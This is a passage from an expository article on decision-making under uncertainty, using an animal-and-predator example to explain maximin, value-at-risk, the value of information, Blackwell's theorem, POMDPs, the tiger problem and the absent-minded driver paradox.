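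The drawback is that the animal never eats and gains nothing from its hearing. Even if it could always tell predators from wind, the worst value would still be −10. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the same problem with choosing medical treatments by maximin, which can mean ignoring the trial data, whatever they are, and quotes Savage's description of the criterion as "ultrapessimistic".

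Using maximin also amounts to assuming a prior. Wald shows that, under general conditions, a maximin rule gives the highest average value under a "least favorable" prior, one that makes the best attainable average as low as possible. For the animal, this prior is certainty that a predator is there.

The reading can still be useful under maximin. The Washington notes describe two urns. The first holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and the second holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball and has to say which urn it came from. Wrongly naming the second urn gives a loss of 10, and wrongly naming the first gives a loss of 6. The maximin rule is to name the first urn for a green ball, the second for a red one, and the first with probability 9/22 for a blue one. The expected loss is then about 2.18 whichever urn the ball came from. Without randomising, the lowest achievable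 worst-case expected loss is 3. So randomising can strictly improve a maximin agent's worst case, whereas an agent with a prior never needs to randomise.

Minimax regret is a less extreme rule that minimises the largest regret, or opportunity loss, across the hidden states. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains regret as the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the harm of doing so. For an animal that flees when the rustle is loud, regret is 0.2 × 35 = 7 with a predator and 0.2 × 10 = 2 with wind. The largest regret is 10 for always fleeing and 35 for always staying, so "flee when loud" is the best of the four tables. A randomised rule reduces the largest regret further. If the animal flees from every loud rustle, and from a soft rustle with probability 1/3, its regret is about 4.67 in both states.

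Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can make a choice between two options depend on a third that the agent rejects. Suppose the animal can adopt only one of two habits, "always flee" or "flee when loud", and can't randomise. Their largest regrets are 8 and 7 respectively, so under minimax regret the animal should flee when the rustle is loud. Now suppose it can also adopt a third habit, always calling the herd, which is worth 0 with a predator and −20 with wind. This habit's largest regret is 28, so the animal won't adopt it. But it makes a better result possible when there is a predator, which raises the largest regrets of the first two habits to 10 and 17, so the animal should switch to always fleeing. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that avoiding such reversals is not a virtue in itself, and that a minimax-regret choice is never dominated when it is unique.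 That is true, but the animal's choice still depends on which options it happens to list.

### Value-at-risk

Some agents know their probabilities but want a guarantee more than a good average. The value-at-risk of an action is the highest payoff that it reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the risk of failure that the agent tolerates. After a loud rustle, the animal has a 15.4% chance of being eaten if it stays and 3.1% if it flees. After a soft rustle, the chances are 1.4% and 0.3%. Its values-at-risk are therefore:

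| Tolerated risk (α) | Loud, stay | Loud, flee | Soft, stay | Soft, flee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | −100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

At 10%, the animal flees when the rustle is loud, as it would if it maximised the average. At 20% it always stays, and would still stay if being eaten were worth −1,000,000. At 1% it flees from soft rustles and is indifferent between fleeing and staying when the rustle is loud. The criterion therefore allows it to flee only from soft rustles, a rule that doesn't maximise the average under any prior.

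The case for value-at-risk is strongest for an agent that needs a certain minimum, such as enough food to survive the night, and for which falling just short is as bad as falling far short. Simeone proves that such an agent needs only a well-chosen prediction set, which contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and not the whole posterior. The agent then applies maximin within the set. If the payoffs are the state-action values and α is 10%, the set can leave out predators after a soft rustle, because wind has a probability of 97%, and the animal stays. After a loud rustle the set must include both states, so the animal flees.

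Wang and Dobriban object that maximin within the set ignores how bad the excluded states are. They choose the action with the highest average payoff in the worst case that the set's guarantee allows. An action's value is then its lowest payoff inside the set, minus α times any further drop to its lowest payoff outside. After a soft rustle, staying is worth 10 − 0.1 × 55 = 4.5 and fleeing is worth −1, so the animal still stays. If staying near a predator were worth −1,000, the value of staying would drop to −91 and the animal should flee. Under maximin within the set, it would still stay.

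Another remedy is to maximise conditional value-at-risk, the average payoff over the worst fraction α of cases. After a loud rustle, with α at 20%, this average is about −75 for staying and −15 for fleeing, so the animal flees.

With value-at-risk, choosing a whole table in advance can also lead to different actions from choosing at each reading. Judged in advance at 10%, "always stay" is worth 10, because the animal gets a meal 95% of the time. "Flee when loud" is worth 0, because the animal gets a meal only 73% of the time. An animal that chose its table in advance would therefore always stay, but on hearing a loud rustle it would want to flee. Tao, Delage and Xu (2025), in *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information*, show that the two approaches agree for some combinations of risk measures and give counterexamples for others.

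### Acting on someone else's probabilities

An agent that wants a high average payoff may not know the probabilities. Suppose the animal relies on a lookout that gives a probability of a predator after each rustle. The lookout is calibrated if predators are present on a fraction p of the occasions when it gives probability p. Simeone shows that if an agent uses only calibrated forecasts, no rule gives a higher average payoff than treating the forecasts as true and taking the best action. The agent will also get the average payoff it calculates from the forecasts.

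Calibration doesn't guarantee a good decision at each reading. A lookout that gave a probability of 0.1 after every rustle would be perfectly calibrated, but the animal would always stay and would average 4.5. A lookout that gave 0.31 after loud rustles and 0.03 after soft ones would also be calibrated, and the animal would average 5.5.

An agent can trust forecasts in every decision exactly when they are calibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that forecasts are calibrated if and only if agents who act on them have no swap regret, whatever their payoffs. An agent has swap regret if it could have raised its average payoff by always replacing one of its actions with another. For example, a lookout that says 0.60 after loud rustles instead of the calibrated 0.31 causes no swap regret if a meal is worth 10, but causes a swap regret of 1.2 if a meal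 is worth 20.

Calibration is hard to check when there are many hidden states, because few occasions share the same forecast. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, find that under a weaker condition, decision calibration, trusting the forecasts is still the best policy in the worst case. Forecasts can also lose calibration when the environment changes. Simeone distinguishes changes in the prior, as when predators become more common, from changes in the sensor model, as when the grass dries out and every step sounds louder.

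### Learning the probabilities from experience

Without a lookout, the animal has to rely on its own experience. Suppose it moves to a new valley and learns the cause of 20 loud rustles, three of which were made by predators. The observed share, 0.15, is below the break-even probability of 2/9, so the animal would stay if it treated that share as the true probability. But 20 cases is a small sample. Simeone notes that, as the sample grows, the estimated value of a given action is too optimistic about half the time.

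One response is to consider every probability that is reasonably consistent with the data. Simeone gives a margin that covers the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For two hidden states and n observations at a given reading, it is

r = √[(2 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With n = 20 and δ = 0.05, r is 0.33, so the probability of a predator could be as high as 0.48. At 0.48, staying is worth about −16 and fleeing about −5, so the animal should flee if it wants the best worst case. It can then be 95% confident that fleeing is worth at least −5 on average. If the observed share stayed at 0.15, the animal would need about 420 loud rustles before staying had the better worst case. This method is much less pessimistic than plain maximin because the worst case improves as data accumulate.

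The other response is to put a prior on the unknown probability and average over it, which allows for the small sample without assuming the worst. If the animal starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, after x predators in n loud rustles its probability of a predator is (x + 1)/(n + 2). Three predators in 20 loud rustles give 4/22, or about 0.18, so the animal should stay. With only two loud rustles and no predators, the observed share is 0, but the averaged probability is 1/4, so it should flee.

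The animal stays if it averages and flees if it uses the margin method, even though it hears the same 20 rustles. Averaging gives the higher expected value if the prior is right, but Simeone's guarantee for it depends on both the prior and the model being correct. The margin method has a guarantee and needs no prior, but it makes the animal miss some meals.

Averaging can also go badly wrong when there are very many unknowns. The Washington notes give an example from Ritov and Wasserman in which a statistician wants the average of some ten billion unknown probabilities. Each observation concerns one of them, picked at random, and its outcome is missing with a known probability. Nearly all the unknowns never appear in the sample. If the prior treats the unknowns as independent, the data provide no information about the ones that don't appear, so the answer depends almost entirely on the prior.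 A simple formula that uses no prior works well. It divides each observed outcome by the probability of observing it, counts missing outcomes as zero, and takes the average.

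## What changes when further readings and actions follow?

So far the animal has heard one rustle and acted once. Many agents can gather more evidence before they commit, and what they do now affects what they will know and face later. Such an agent may have reason to take an action just for the information it brings. To weigh that information against food and danger, we first need to calculate the value of a reading.

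### The value of a reading

The value of information is the best expected value an agent can reach with a reading, minus the best it can reach without one. Without its ears, the animal does best to stay at every rustle, which has an expected value of 4.5. Hearing raises this to 5.5, so hearing is worth 1.0. Perfect knowledge of the hidden state would raise it to 8, so that knowledge is worth 3.5. If listening reduced the animal's payoff by 1.2, it would do better to ignore the rustle and go on eating.

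The value depends on the prior:

| Share of rustles from predators | Best without ears | Best with ears | Best with perfect knowledge | Value of hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 (2/9) | −2.22 | 2.44 | 5.56 | 4.67 |
| 0.40 | −4.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | −6.00 | −6.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

If predators cause only 5% of rustles, a loud rustle raises the probability of a predator to 0.17. This is still below the break-even point of 2/9, so the animal stays whatever it hears, and hearing does not increase its expected value. Hearing is worth most when the probability before listening is at the break-even point, where staying and fleeing have equal expected value.

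No entry in the last column is negative, and this is true in general. The result is usually called Good's theorem, after I. J. Good's 1967 note. Without the reading, an agent has to choose one action for all readings, so the best it can get is

max over a of Σₒ W(a,o)

With the reading, it can choose again each time and gets

Σₒ [max over a of W(a,o)]

A rule that takes the same action at every reading is a decision function, so by the earlier proof the second quantity is at least as large as the first. The two are equal only if one action is best at every reading that can occur. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents Good's proof as swapping the order of a maximum and a sum.

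The theorem assumes that the reading costs nothing and that taking it doesn't affect what later actions can achieve. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, leaving it useless. The agent also has to expect that it will respond well to what it learns. A prisoner whose captor is about to make them believe the opposite of every experimental result has no reason to run an experiment. The agent doesn't have to learn a definite proposition such as "loud", since Skyrms extends the theorem to any change of belief that the agent regards beforehand as learning, in roughly the sense that Maher's drug example was meant to illustrate.

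The theorem can also fail in evidential decision theory, which values an action by the outcomes expected given that the agent takes it. Suppose a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a visible $1,000 behind. You may look into the box before choosing. Skyrms argues that an evidential agent will refuse to look, because after looking it would take the $1,000 whatever it saw, and taking it is evidence that the box is empty. Because of cases like this, Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". The theorem holds for the animal, because its choice gives no further evidence about predators.

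### When one sensor is better than another

Suppose the animal could rely on a bird instead of its own ears. The bird gives an alarm call for half of all predators and never for the wind. When predators cause 10% of rustles, the bird is the better sensor, since an animal that flees only at its calls averages 6.25. When they cause 40%, the animal should flee whether or not the bird calls, so the bird is worth nothing, while the ears are still worth 2. The better sensor therefore depends on the prior, and it can depend on the payoffs in the same way.

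Some sensors are better whatever the prior and payoffs. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, connects this to whether one sensor's readings could be produced from the other's by adding noise. Write x for a reading of sensor A and y for a reading of sensor B. B is a garbling of A if there are probabilities G(y|x), the same in every hidden state, such that

P(y|s) = Σₓ P(x|s) G(y|x)

Rounding a continuous reading is a garbling in which G is deterministic. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example in which G is random. Sensor A has three readings, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Replacing the middle reading with one of the outer two, chosen by a fair coin flip, gives a sensor with two readings, whose probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 in one state and 0.25 and 0.75 in the other.

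By Blackwell's theorem, sensor A is at least as good as sensor B for every prior and every payoff table if and only if B is a garbling of A, meaning that adding noise to A's readings can reproduce B's. The "if" direction holds because an agent with sensor A can add that noise and then follow any rule designed for B, so it can do at least as well as an agent with B.

Conversely, if B isn't a garbling of A, there is a decision problem in which B is better. The proof uses a separating argument like the one for the complete class theorem. The sensors that can be made by garbling A form a convex set. If B lies outside it, some plane separates B from the set, and the plane's coefficients provide a payoff for each pair of s and y. If each y names an action and every state has the same prior probability, an agent with sensor B that takes the action named by its reading has a higher expected value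 than any agent with sensor A can reach.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for two hidden states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the general result for sensors with finitely many readings, and gives a new proof that also covers sensors with infinitely many. With two states, comparing sensors means comparing their two kinds of error. The ears miss 20% of predators and give false alarms for 20% of wind rustles. An animal that relied on the bird could reach the same rate of false alarms by also fleeing from a random fifth of the rustles at which the bird is silent, but it would still miss 40% of predators. An animal that wanted no false alarms would miss half the predators if it relied on the bird, and all of them if it relied on its ears, because it could never flee. Each sensor does better at one of these false-alarm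 rates, so neither is a garbling of the other.

We can also compare sensors by the posteriors they produce. The posteriors averaged over the readings always equal the prior, but a better sensor spreads them further apart. In QuantEcon's example, with two equally likely states, the posteriors for the first state are 0.86, 0.5 and 0.14 with the original sensor and 0.75 and 0.25 with the garbled one. Adding noise mixes the posteriors, which can only pull them towards the prior, so adding noise to the garbled sensor can't recover the original.

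### Actions that change the state

If the animal could hear a second rustle before acting, with independent noise and the same sensor model, its expected value would rise from 5.5 to 6.38. But while it waits, a predator may come closer or wander off. Waiting is then an action with its own transitions and payoffs, and the state it leads to is the hidden state for the next decision.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of this kind of problem. At each step the agent chooses an action a. The hidden state changes from s to s' with probability P(s'|s,a), and the agent receives a payoff with mean q(s,a). It then gets a reading o, with probability P(o|s',a), and chooses again. The reading may depend on the action as well as the new state. For example, an animal hears more if it raises its head than if it goes on chewing. "Markov" means that what happens next depends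 on the past only through the present state and action. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, illustrate the theory with machine maintenance, where an operator can't see how worn a machine is inside and has to decide when to stop it for inspection or repair.

The agent's belief, b, gives the probability of each hidden state in the light of everything that has happened so far. At the start it is the prior. To update it, the agent first allows for the effect of its action. Before any new reading, the probability of being in s' is

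Σₛ P(s'|s,a) b(s)

This serves as the prior for the new reading, and Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

b'(s') = P(o|s',a) Σₛ P(s'|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all s'.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an agent in a row of four squares. The third square from the west is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent knows only that it is not at the goal, so it gives each of the other squares a probability of 1/3. It then tries to move east. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, but stays where it is if it runs into a wall. The probabilities of the four squares, from west to east, are now 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The agent then observes that it hasn't reached the goal. Setting the third probability to 0 and rescaling the others gives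 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent tries to move east again and still doesn't reach the goal, the probability that it is in the last square rises to 0.74.

Here the agent becomes more certain with each step, but a step can also make an agent less certain. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) describes a robot moving along a circular corridor with three identical doors. After seeing one door, the robot has learned little about where it is. Once it moves on and sees another, it is much more certain, because the doors are unevenly spaced. After one more move it is less certain again, because it doesn't know exactly how far it has travelled and seeing plain corridor does little to narrow down its position.

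### Why the belief can replace the history

An agent could instead remember every action and reading. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so a table with an action for each would soon be too large to use. Control theorists showed in the 1960s that the belief is enough to choose the best action. Kaelbling and colleagues cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) for this result.

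The reason is simple. A plan for the remaining steps specifies an action now and another after each possible sequence of later readings. If the true state is s, the plan has some expected total payoff, α(s). This number doesn't depend on how the agent got there, because the past affects the future only through s. The agent doesn't know s, so the plan is worth

Σₛ b(s) α(s)

If two histories lead to the same belief, any given plan has the same expected value after either, so the same plan is best after both. The agent can therefore forget the history and keep only the belief without losing expected value. It can also update that belief using only the latest action and reading.

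*The Bayesian Agent*, a blog post by royf (2012), describes the belief as a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps all the information in the history that bears on the present state and nothing else. An agent with fixed payoffs may need to remember even less. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, describes a four-by-four grid where every square looks the same except the goal in the bottom right corner. The best policy is to alternate between moving down and moving right. Although the agent's belief changes constantly, the agent only has to remember which move comes next.

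The argument requires the hidden state to include everything that affects the future. If predators became bolder each time the animal failed to flee, the state would have to include their boldness. A belief only about whether a predator was present would not be enough, because the best action could differ between two histories that led to the same belief.

### The Bellman equation

Let Vₜ(b) be the highest expected total payoff that an agent with belief b can get from its next t actions. With no actions left it is zero. Otherwise,

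Vₜ(b) = max over a of [ Σₛ b(s) q(s,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) Vₜ₋₁(b') ]

where b' is the belief after action a and reading o. This is the Bellman equation for the problem. The first sum is the average immediate payoff and the second is the average value of the belief that the agent will have next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues note that discounting is equivalent to adding up undiscounted payoffs when the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. With a fixed number of steps, γ can be 1.

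With one action left, the second sum disappears and the equation reduces to the original rule of choosing the action with the highest average payoff under the posterior. The agent can therefore work backwards, finding the best last action for every belief, then the best action with two steps left, and so on. The earlier proof applies at each stage because the agent can choose a different continuation after each reading, and each choice affects only one term of the second sum.

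Cassandra and colleagues explain that the agent can't raise the first sum by deluding itself that it is in a good state, because its beliefs have to follow from the transitions and the sensor model. The average payoff under the belief is the payoff that the agent will get on average if these are accurate, but the two can differ if they are wrong.

In a POMDP, paying for a test is one more action, with a negative payoff and an informative reading, so the equation has no separate rule for gathering information. Raiffa and Schlaifer's manufacturer, by contrast, first worked out how to use a test and then decided whether to pay for it.

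### The tiger problem

The standard small example is the tiger problem, which appears in both papers by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman. An agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. Opening the reward door yields +10, and opening the tiger's door yields −100. The agent can also listen, which yields −1 and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. Listening doesn't move the tiger, but after the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again.

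If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. Each report of a tiger on the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each report of one on the right divides them by the same number. Opposite reports therefore cancel, and a long history of listening comes down to a single number, the difference between the two counts:

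| Extra reports of "left" | P(tiger on left) | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 9.4 |

With one action left, the agent should open a door only if the expected value of doing so exceeds the −1 for listening, which requires a probability above 0.9 that the door is safe.

Suppose the agent has three actions and doesn't discount. It listens twice, at a cost of 2. The two reports agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and the agent then opens the other door, which is worth 6.68 on average. If they disagree, it is back at 0.5, where its best last action is to listen again for −1. The plan is worth

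−2 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1) ≈ 2.7

Opening a door at once is worth −45.

Kaelbling and colleagues find that an agent that can act only twice should listen first, whatever it believes. This follows from Good's theorem, although they call it surprising. Opening a door puts the tiger back in a random place, so an agent that opens a door first does best to listen next. Listening reduces its total reward by 1 in either order, but if it listens first it can use the report to choose its last action. Even an agent that is certain of the tiger's location does no worse by listening first.

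The example also shows why an agent can't always judge readings one at a time. If the agent can also do nothing at no cost, a single report is worth nothing on its own, because it never moves the agent's belief far enough from 0.5 to make opening a door worthwhile. But two reports cost 2 and have an expected value of 0.745 × 6.68, or about 4.98, for a net gain of 2.98. An agent that took only readings whose individual value exceeded their cost would therefore do nothing forever.

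A shortcut that Cassandra and colleagues discuss has the same flaw. The agent chooses its next action as if its uncertainty would vanish one step later. With the free option added, an agent that starts out considering both tiger locations equally likely would never listen, because it would expect to learn the location anyway. They note that agents using this shortcut don't act to gain information, which makes them suboptimal in many environments.

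When the problem goes on indefinitely with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If the agent opens only one door and there is no discounting, it does better to wait for a difference of three, which averages about 5.2 after subtracting the penalties for listening, compared with 4.0 for a difference of two. But when there is always another pair of doors, listening delays the next reward, so a difference of two averages more per action (1.08) than a difference of three (0.98). If listening is right with probability 0.65 instead of 0.85, the agent in the discounted problem should wait for a difference of five.

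### The shape of the value function

Solving the Bellman equation means finding Vₜ for infinitely many beliefs. Smallwood and Sondik showed that Vₜ is piecewise linear and convex when only finitely many steps remain, so it can be stored as a finite list of numbers.

The value of a plan, Σₛ b(s) α(s), is linear in the belief b. With two hidden states, the graph of each plan's value against p, the probability of one of the states, is a straight line. If there are finitely many actions and readings, there are finitely many plans for t steps. Vₜ(b) is the value of the best plan at b, so the graph of Vₜ follows the highest line at each p. It is made of straight segments, and its slope never decreases as p increases. With three states, the lines become planes and the graph of Vₜ becomes a convex surface made of flat pieces.

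In the tiger problem with two actions left, five plans form the upper edge:

| Plan | Value if tiger on left | Value if tiger on right | Best when P(tiger on left) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open left whatever the report | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |
| Listen, then open left if the report is "right", otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
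| Listen, then open right if the report is "left", otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Listen, then open right whatever the report | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |

The agent can average the two values in each row, weighted by its belief, and choose the plan with the highest average. At p = 0.85, for example, the fourth plan is worth 0.85 × 7.35 − 0.15 × 16.85 = 3.72. The agent can then follow the chosen plan to the end without calculating any further beliefs.

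Convexity means that the value of an average of beliefs is never higher than the average of their values. A free reading replaces the present belief with one of several possible posteriors whose average is the present belief, so on average it can't lower the agent's value. This is Good's theorem with all the later decisions included. Kaelbling and colleagues explain the convex shape more intuitively. Near the middle of the belief space, the agent is too uncertain to fit its actions to the state, but near the corners it is almost certain of the state and can.

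With infinitely many steps and a discount factor below 1, the value function is still convex but may consist of infinitely many pieces. A long enough finite horizon approximates it to any desired accuracy.

### What an exact solution costs

Working backwards avoids comparing every plan from scratch, but the number of candidates can still grow extremely fast. A plan for t steps consists of an action and, for each reading, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. If N plans are available for t − 1 steps, there are

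|A| × N to the power |O|

candidates for t steps. The tiger problem has three actions and two readings, so there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four.

Most of them are not best at any belief, so the agent can discard them before going further back. Of the 27 plans for two steps, only the five in the table are needed, which leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates for three steps. An algorithm can check whether a plan is best at some belief by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Cassandra and colleagues developed a faster method that searches for beliefs where the current list lacks the best plan. Even so, the largest problem they tried had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 readings, and took just under half an hour.

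Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2006) gives the worst case for the exact method as doubly exponential in the number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. *POMDP solution* cites a 1999 result by Madani and colleagues that the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case.

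Updating the belief is much easier than choosing the best action for it. Pineau and colleagues report that robots could update beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact policies seemed infeasible to compute for more than a few dozen states. They attribute this difficulty less to the number of states than to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with the horizon.

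Pineau and colleagues' method, point-based value iteration, calculates the best plan only at a selected set of beliefs and uses those plans everywhere else. It therefore never keeps more plans than there are selected beliefs, and each backward step takes polynomial time. The method works best when the agent could reach the selected beliefs from its starting point. They used it on problems with about a thousand states, including one in which a robot searches for a missing person.

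They also prove that the error in the value function is at most

(highest payoff − lowest payoff) × δ / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest selected one, measured by adding up the differences in the probabilities. More closely spaced beliefs therefore give a better guarantee, but the guarantee can be very weak. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, selecting a belief at every hundredth between 0 and 1 makes δ equal to 0.01, and the bound is 440. The true value has to lie between −20, which the agent gets by listening forever, and 200, which it would get by finding the reward at every step. A bound of 440 thus rules out nothing, although a hundred points are far more than a problem with so few useful plans needs. The evidence that the method works well comes from experiments more than from the bound.

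## When does choosing the best action at each reading fail?

The optimal rule chooses an action for each reading separately. This works when any action can be paired with any reading, the action chosen for one reading doesn't affect the value of the action chosen for another, and the choice of actions doesn't change how often each reading occurs. If any of these conditions fails, an agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each reading may do worse than it could, even if its probabilities and payoffs are all correct. The rule also assumes that the agent wants a high average payoff, which isn't true of agents that follow maximin or value-at-risk.

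### Limits shared between readings

Suppose the animal must not flee from more than 5% of wind rustles, because the herd ignores an animal that raises too many false alarms. With the continuous sensor, where loudness has mean 0 for wind and mean 2 for predators, the best cut point was 1.47, which makes the animal flee from 7% of wind rustles. At a loudness of 1.5, fleeing still scores higher than staying, and fleeing at that reading alone would use almost none of the 5% allowance. But fleeing at every reading where it scores higher would exceed the limit, so the animal must stay at some of them.

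It can find out which ones by putting a price, λ, on each flight from the wind. The score of fleeing becomes

W(flee,x) − λ P(wind) p(x|wind)

and the score of staying is unchanged. For any given λ, the animal can again choose separately at each reading. A false alarm now costs 10 + λ, so the animal should flee when

p(x|predator) / p(x|wind) > 0.9 × (10 + λ) / (0.1 × 35)

Raising λ moves the cut point up. At a cut point of 1.645, the animal flees from 5% of wind rustles. The likelihood ratio there is about 3.63, which makes λ about 4.1. The animal's average payoff, excluding the added penalty, is 6.29, compared with 6.32 without the limit.

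The price λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising something under a constraint. To see that it gives the best rule, let F(d) be the share of wind rustles from which rule d flees, and let b be the rule with its cut point at 1.645. By the original proof, no rule has a higher value of V(d) − 0.9λF(d) than b. Therefore

V(d) ≤ V(b) − 0.9λ [F(b) − F(d)]

Any rule within the limit has F(d) ≤ 0.05 = F(b), so the last term can't raise the right-hand side above V(b). The multiplier also measures how much the expected value would rise if the limit were relaxed slightly. Going from 5% to 5.1% would add about 0.004.

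Neyman and Pearson used the same reasoning in 1933 to find good statistical tests without a prior. By their lemma, an animal that may flee from at most a given share of wind rustles detects the largest share of predators if it flees whenever the likelihood ratio is above a constant set by that limit. The prior and the payoffs don't affect the constant as long as the animal wants to use its whole allowance. With a 5% limit, the cut point would stay at 1.645 even if predators became twice as common. But if a meal were worth 20, the animal's best cut point would be 1.90 even without a limit, so using the full 5% would make it flee too often.

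A shared limit can also make randomising worthwhile. If the animal hears only "loud" or "soft", 20% of wind rustles are loud, so the only deterministic table within the limit is "always stay", which is worth 4.5. Fleeing from a random quarter of loud rustles is also within the limit and is worth 4.75. The limit then acts like a penalty of about 5.6 for each flight from wind, which makes staying and fleeing score equally at a loud rustle. The animal has to break this tie by fleeing just often enough to reach the limit, whereas without a limit it could break a tie in any way.

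### The absent-minded driver

An agent that acts repeatedly can replace its memory of past events with a belief state, but it still has to remember that belief. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who can't remember one. The driver is going home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. So there is only one reading, "at an intersection", and the decision function has one row.

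Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. A driver who continues with probability p, deciding afresh at each intersection, reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p). The expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A fair coin would give 1.25. Randomising helps because the driver may use the same row twice on one trip, and getting home requires a different action each time. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that, for a single decision maker who wants a high average and has no shared limits, random actions can be strictly better only in cases like this, where the same reading can come up twice in one course of events.

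Suppose the driver planned always to continue, but reconsiders on reaching an intersection. Under that plan the driver passes both intersections, so each is equally likely to be the present one, and exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. This is more than the 1 for continuing, even though the driver has learned nothing, since reaching an intersection was certain. Acting on this reasoning would also make the equal probabilities wrong, because a driver who always exits is always at the first intersection, where exiting is worth 0.

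The conflict remains if the driver randomises. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two-thirds of trips, so the probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. If the driver now picks a new p for this intersection and any later one, the choice seems to be worth

0.6 (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. The driver would therefore want to continue half as often as planned.

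Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations at the two stages differ but deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one intersection controls only the action there. If the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and exiting is worth the same, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) notes Aumann and colleagues' general result that every plan that is optimal beforehand also passes this test at the moment of action.

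In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) question why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances may come up later. If the driver assumes that the new choice will also apply at the next intersection, the only plan the driver will keep after reconsidering it is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. They conclude that the problem allows several reasonable analyses, because the standard model doesn't specify what a driver controls at an intersection.

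But the plan made beforehand is best for an agent that wants the highest average payoff per trip. The figure of 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it averages over intersections, and so counts twice every trip that reaches the second one. Piccione and Rubinstein report a related point by Grove and Halpern, that before setting out the driver would consider 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip, but would refuse the same offer at an intersection.

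### Policies without memory

An agent that acts indefinitely faces a similar problem if its action depends only on its latest reading. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan call such a policy memoryless in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Their main example has two states that look the same. In one state, action A earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while B loses R and leaves it where it is. In the other state, the effects are reversed.

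An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. An agent that chooses by a fair coin averages 0, and one that could see the state would earn R every time. Since R can be any size, a random memoryless policy can do better than every fixed one by any amount, and still do worse by any amount than an agent that sees the state.

Choosing the best action for the reading doesn't help here, because the probability of each state depends on the policy. If the agent takes A 90% of the time, it spends 90% of its time in the state where A is wrong, so B looks better. If it switches to taking B 90% of the time, A looks better. The agent has a reason to switch unless it takes each action 50% of the time.

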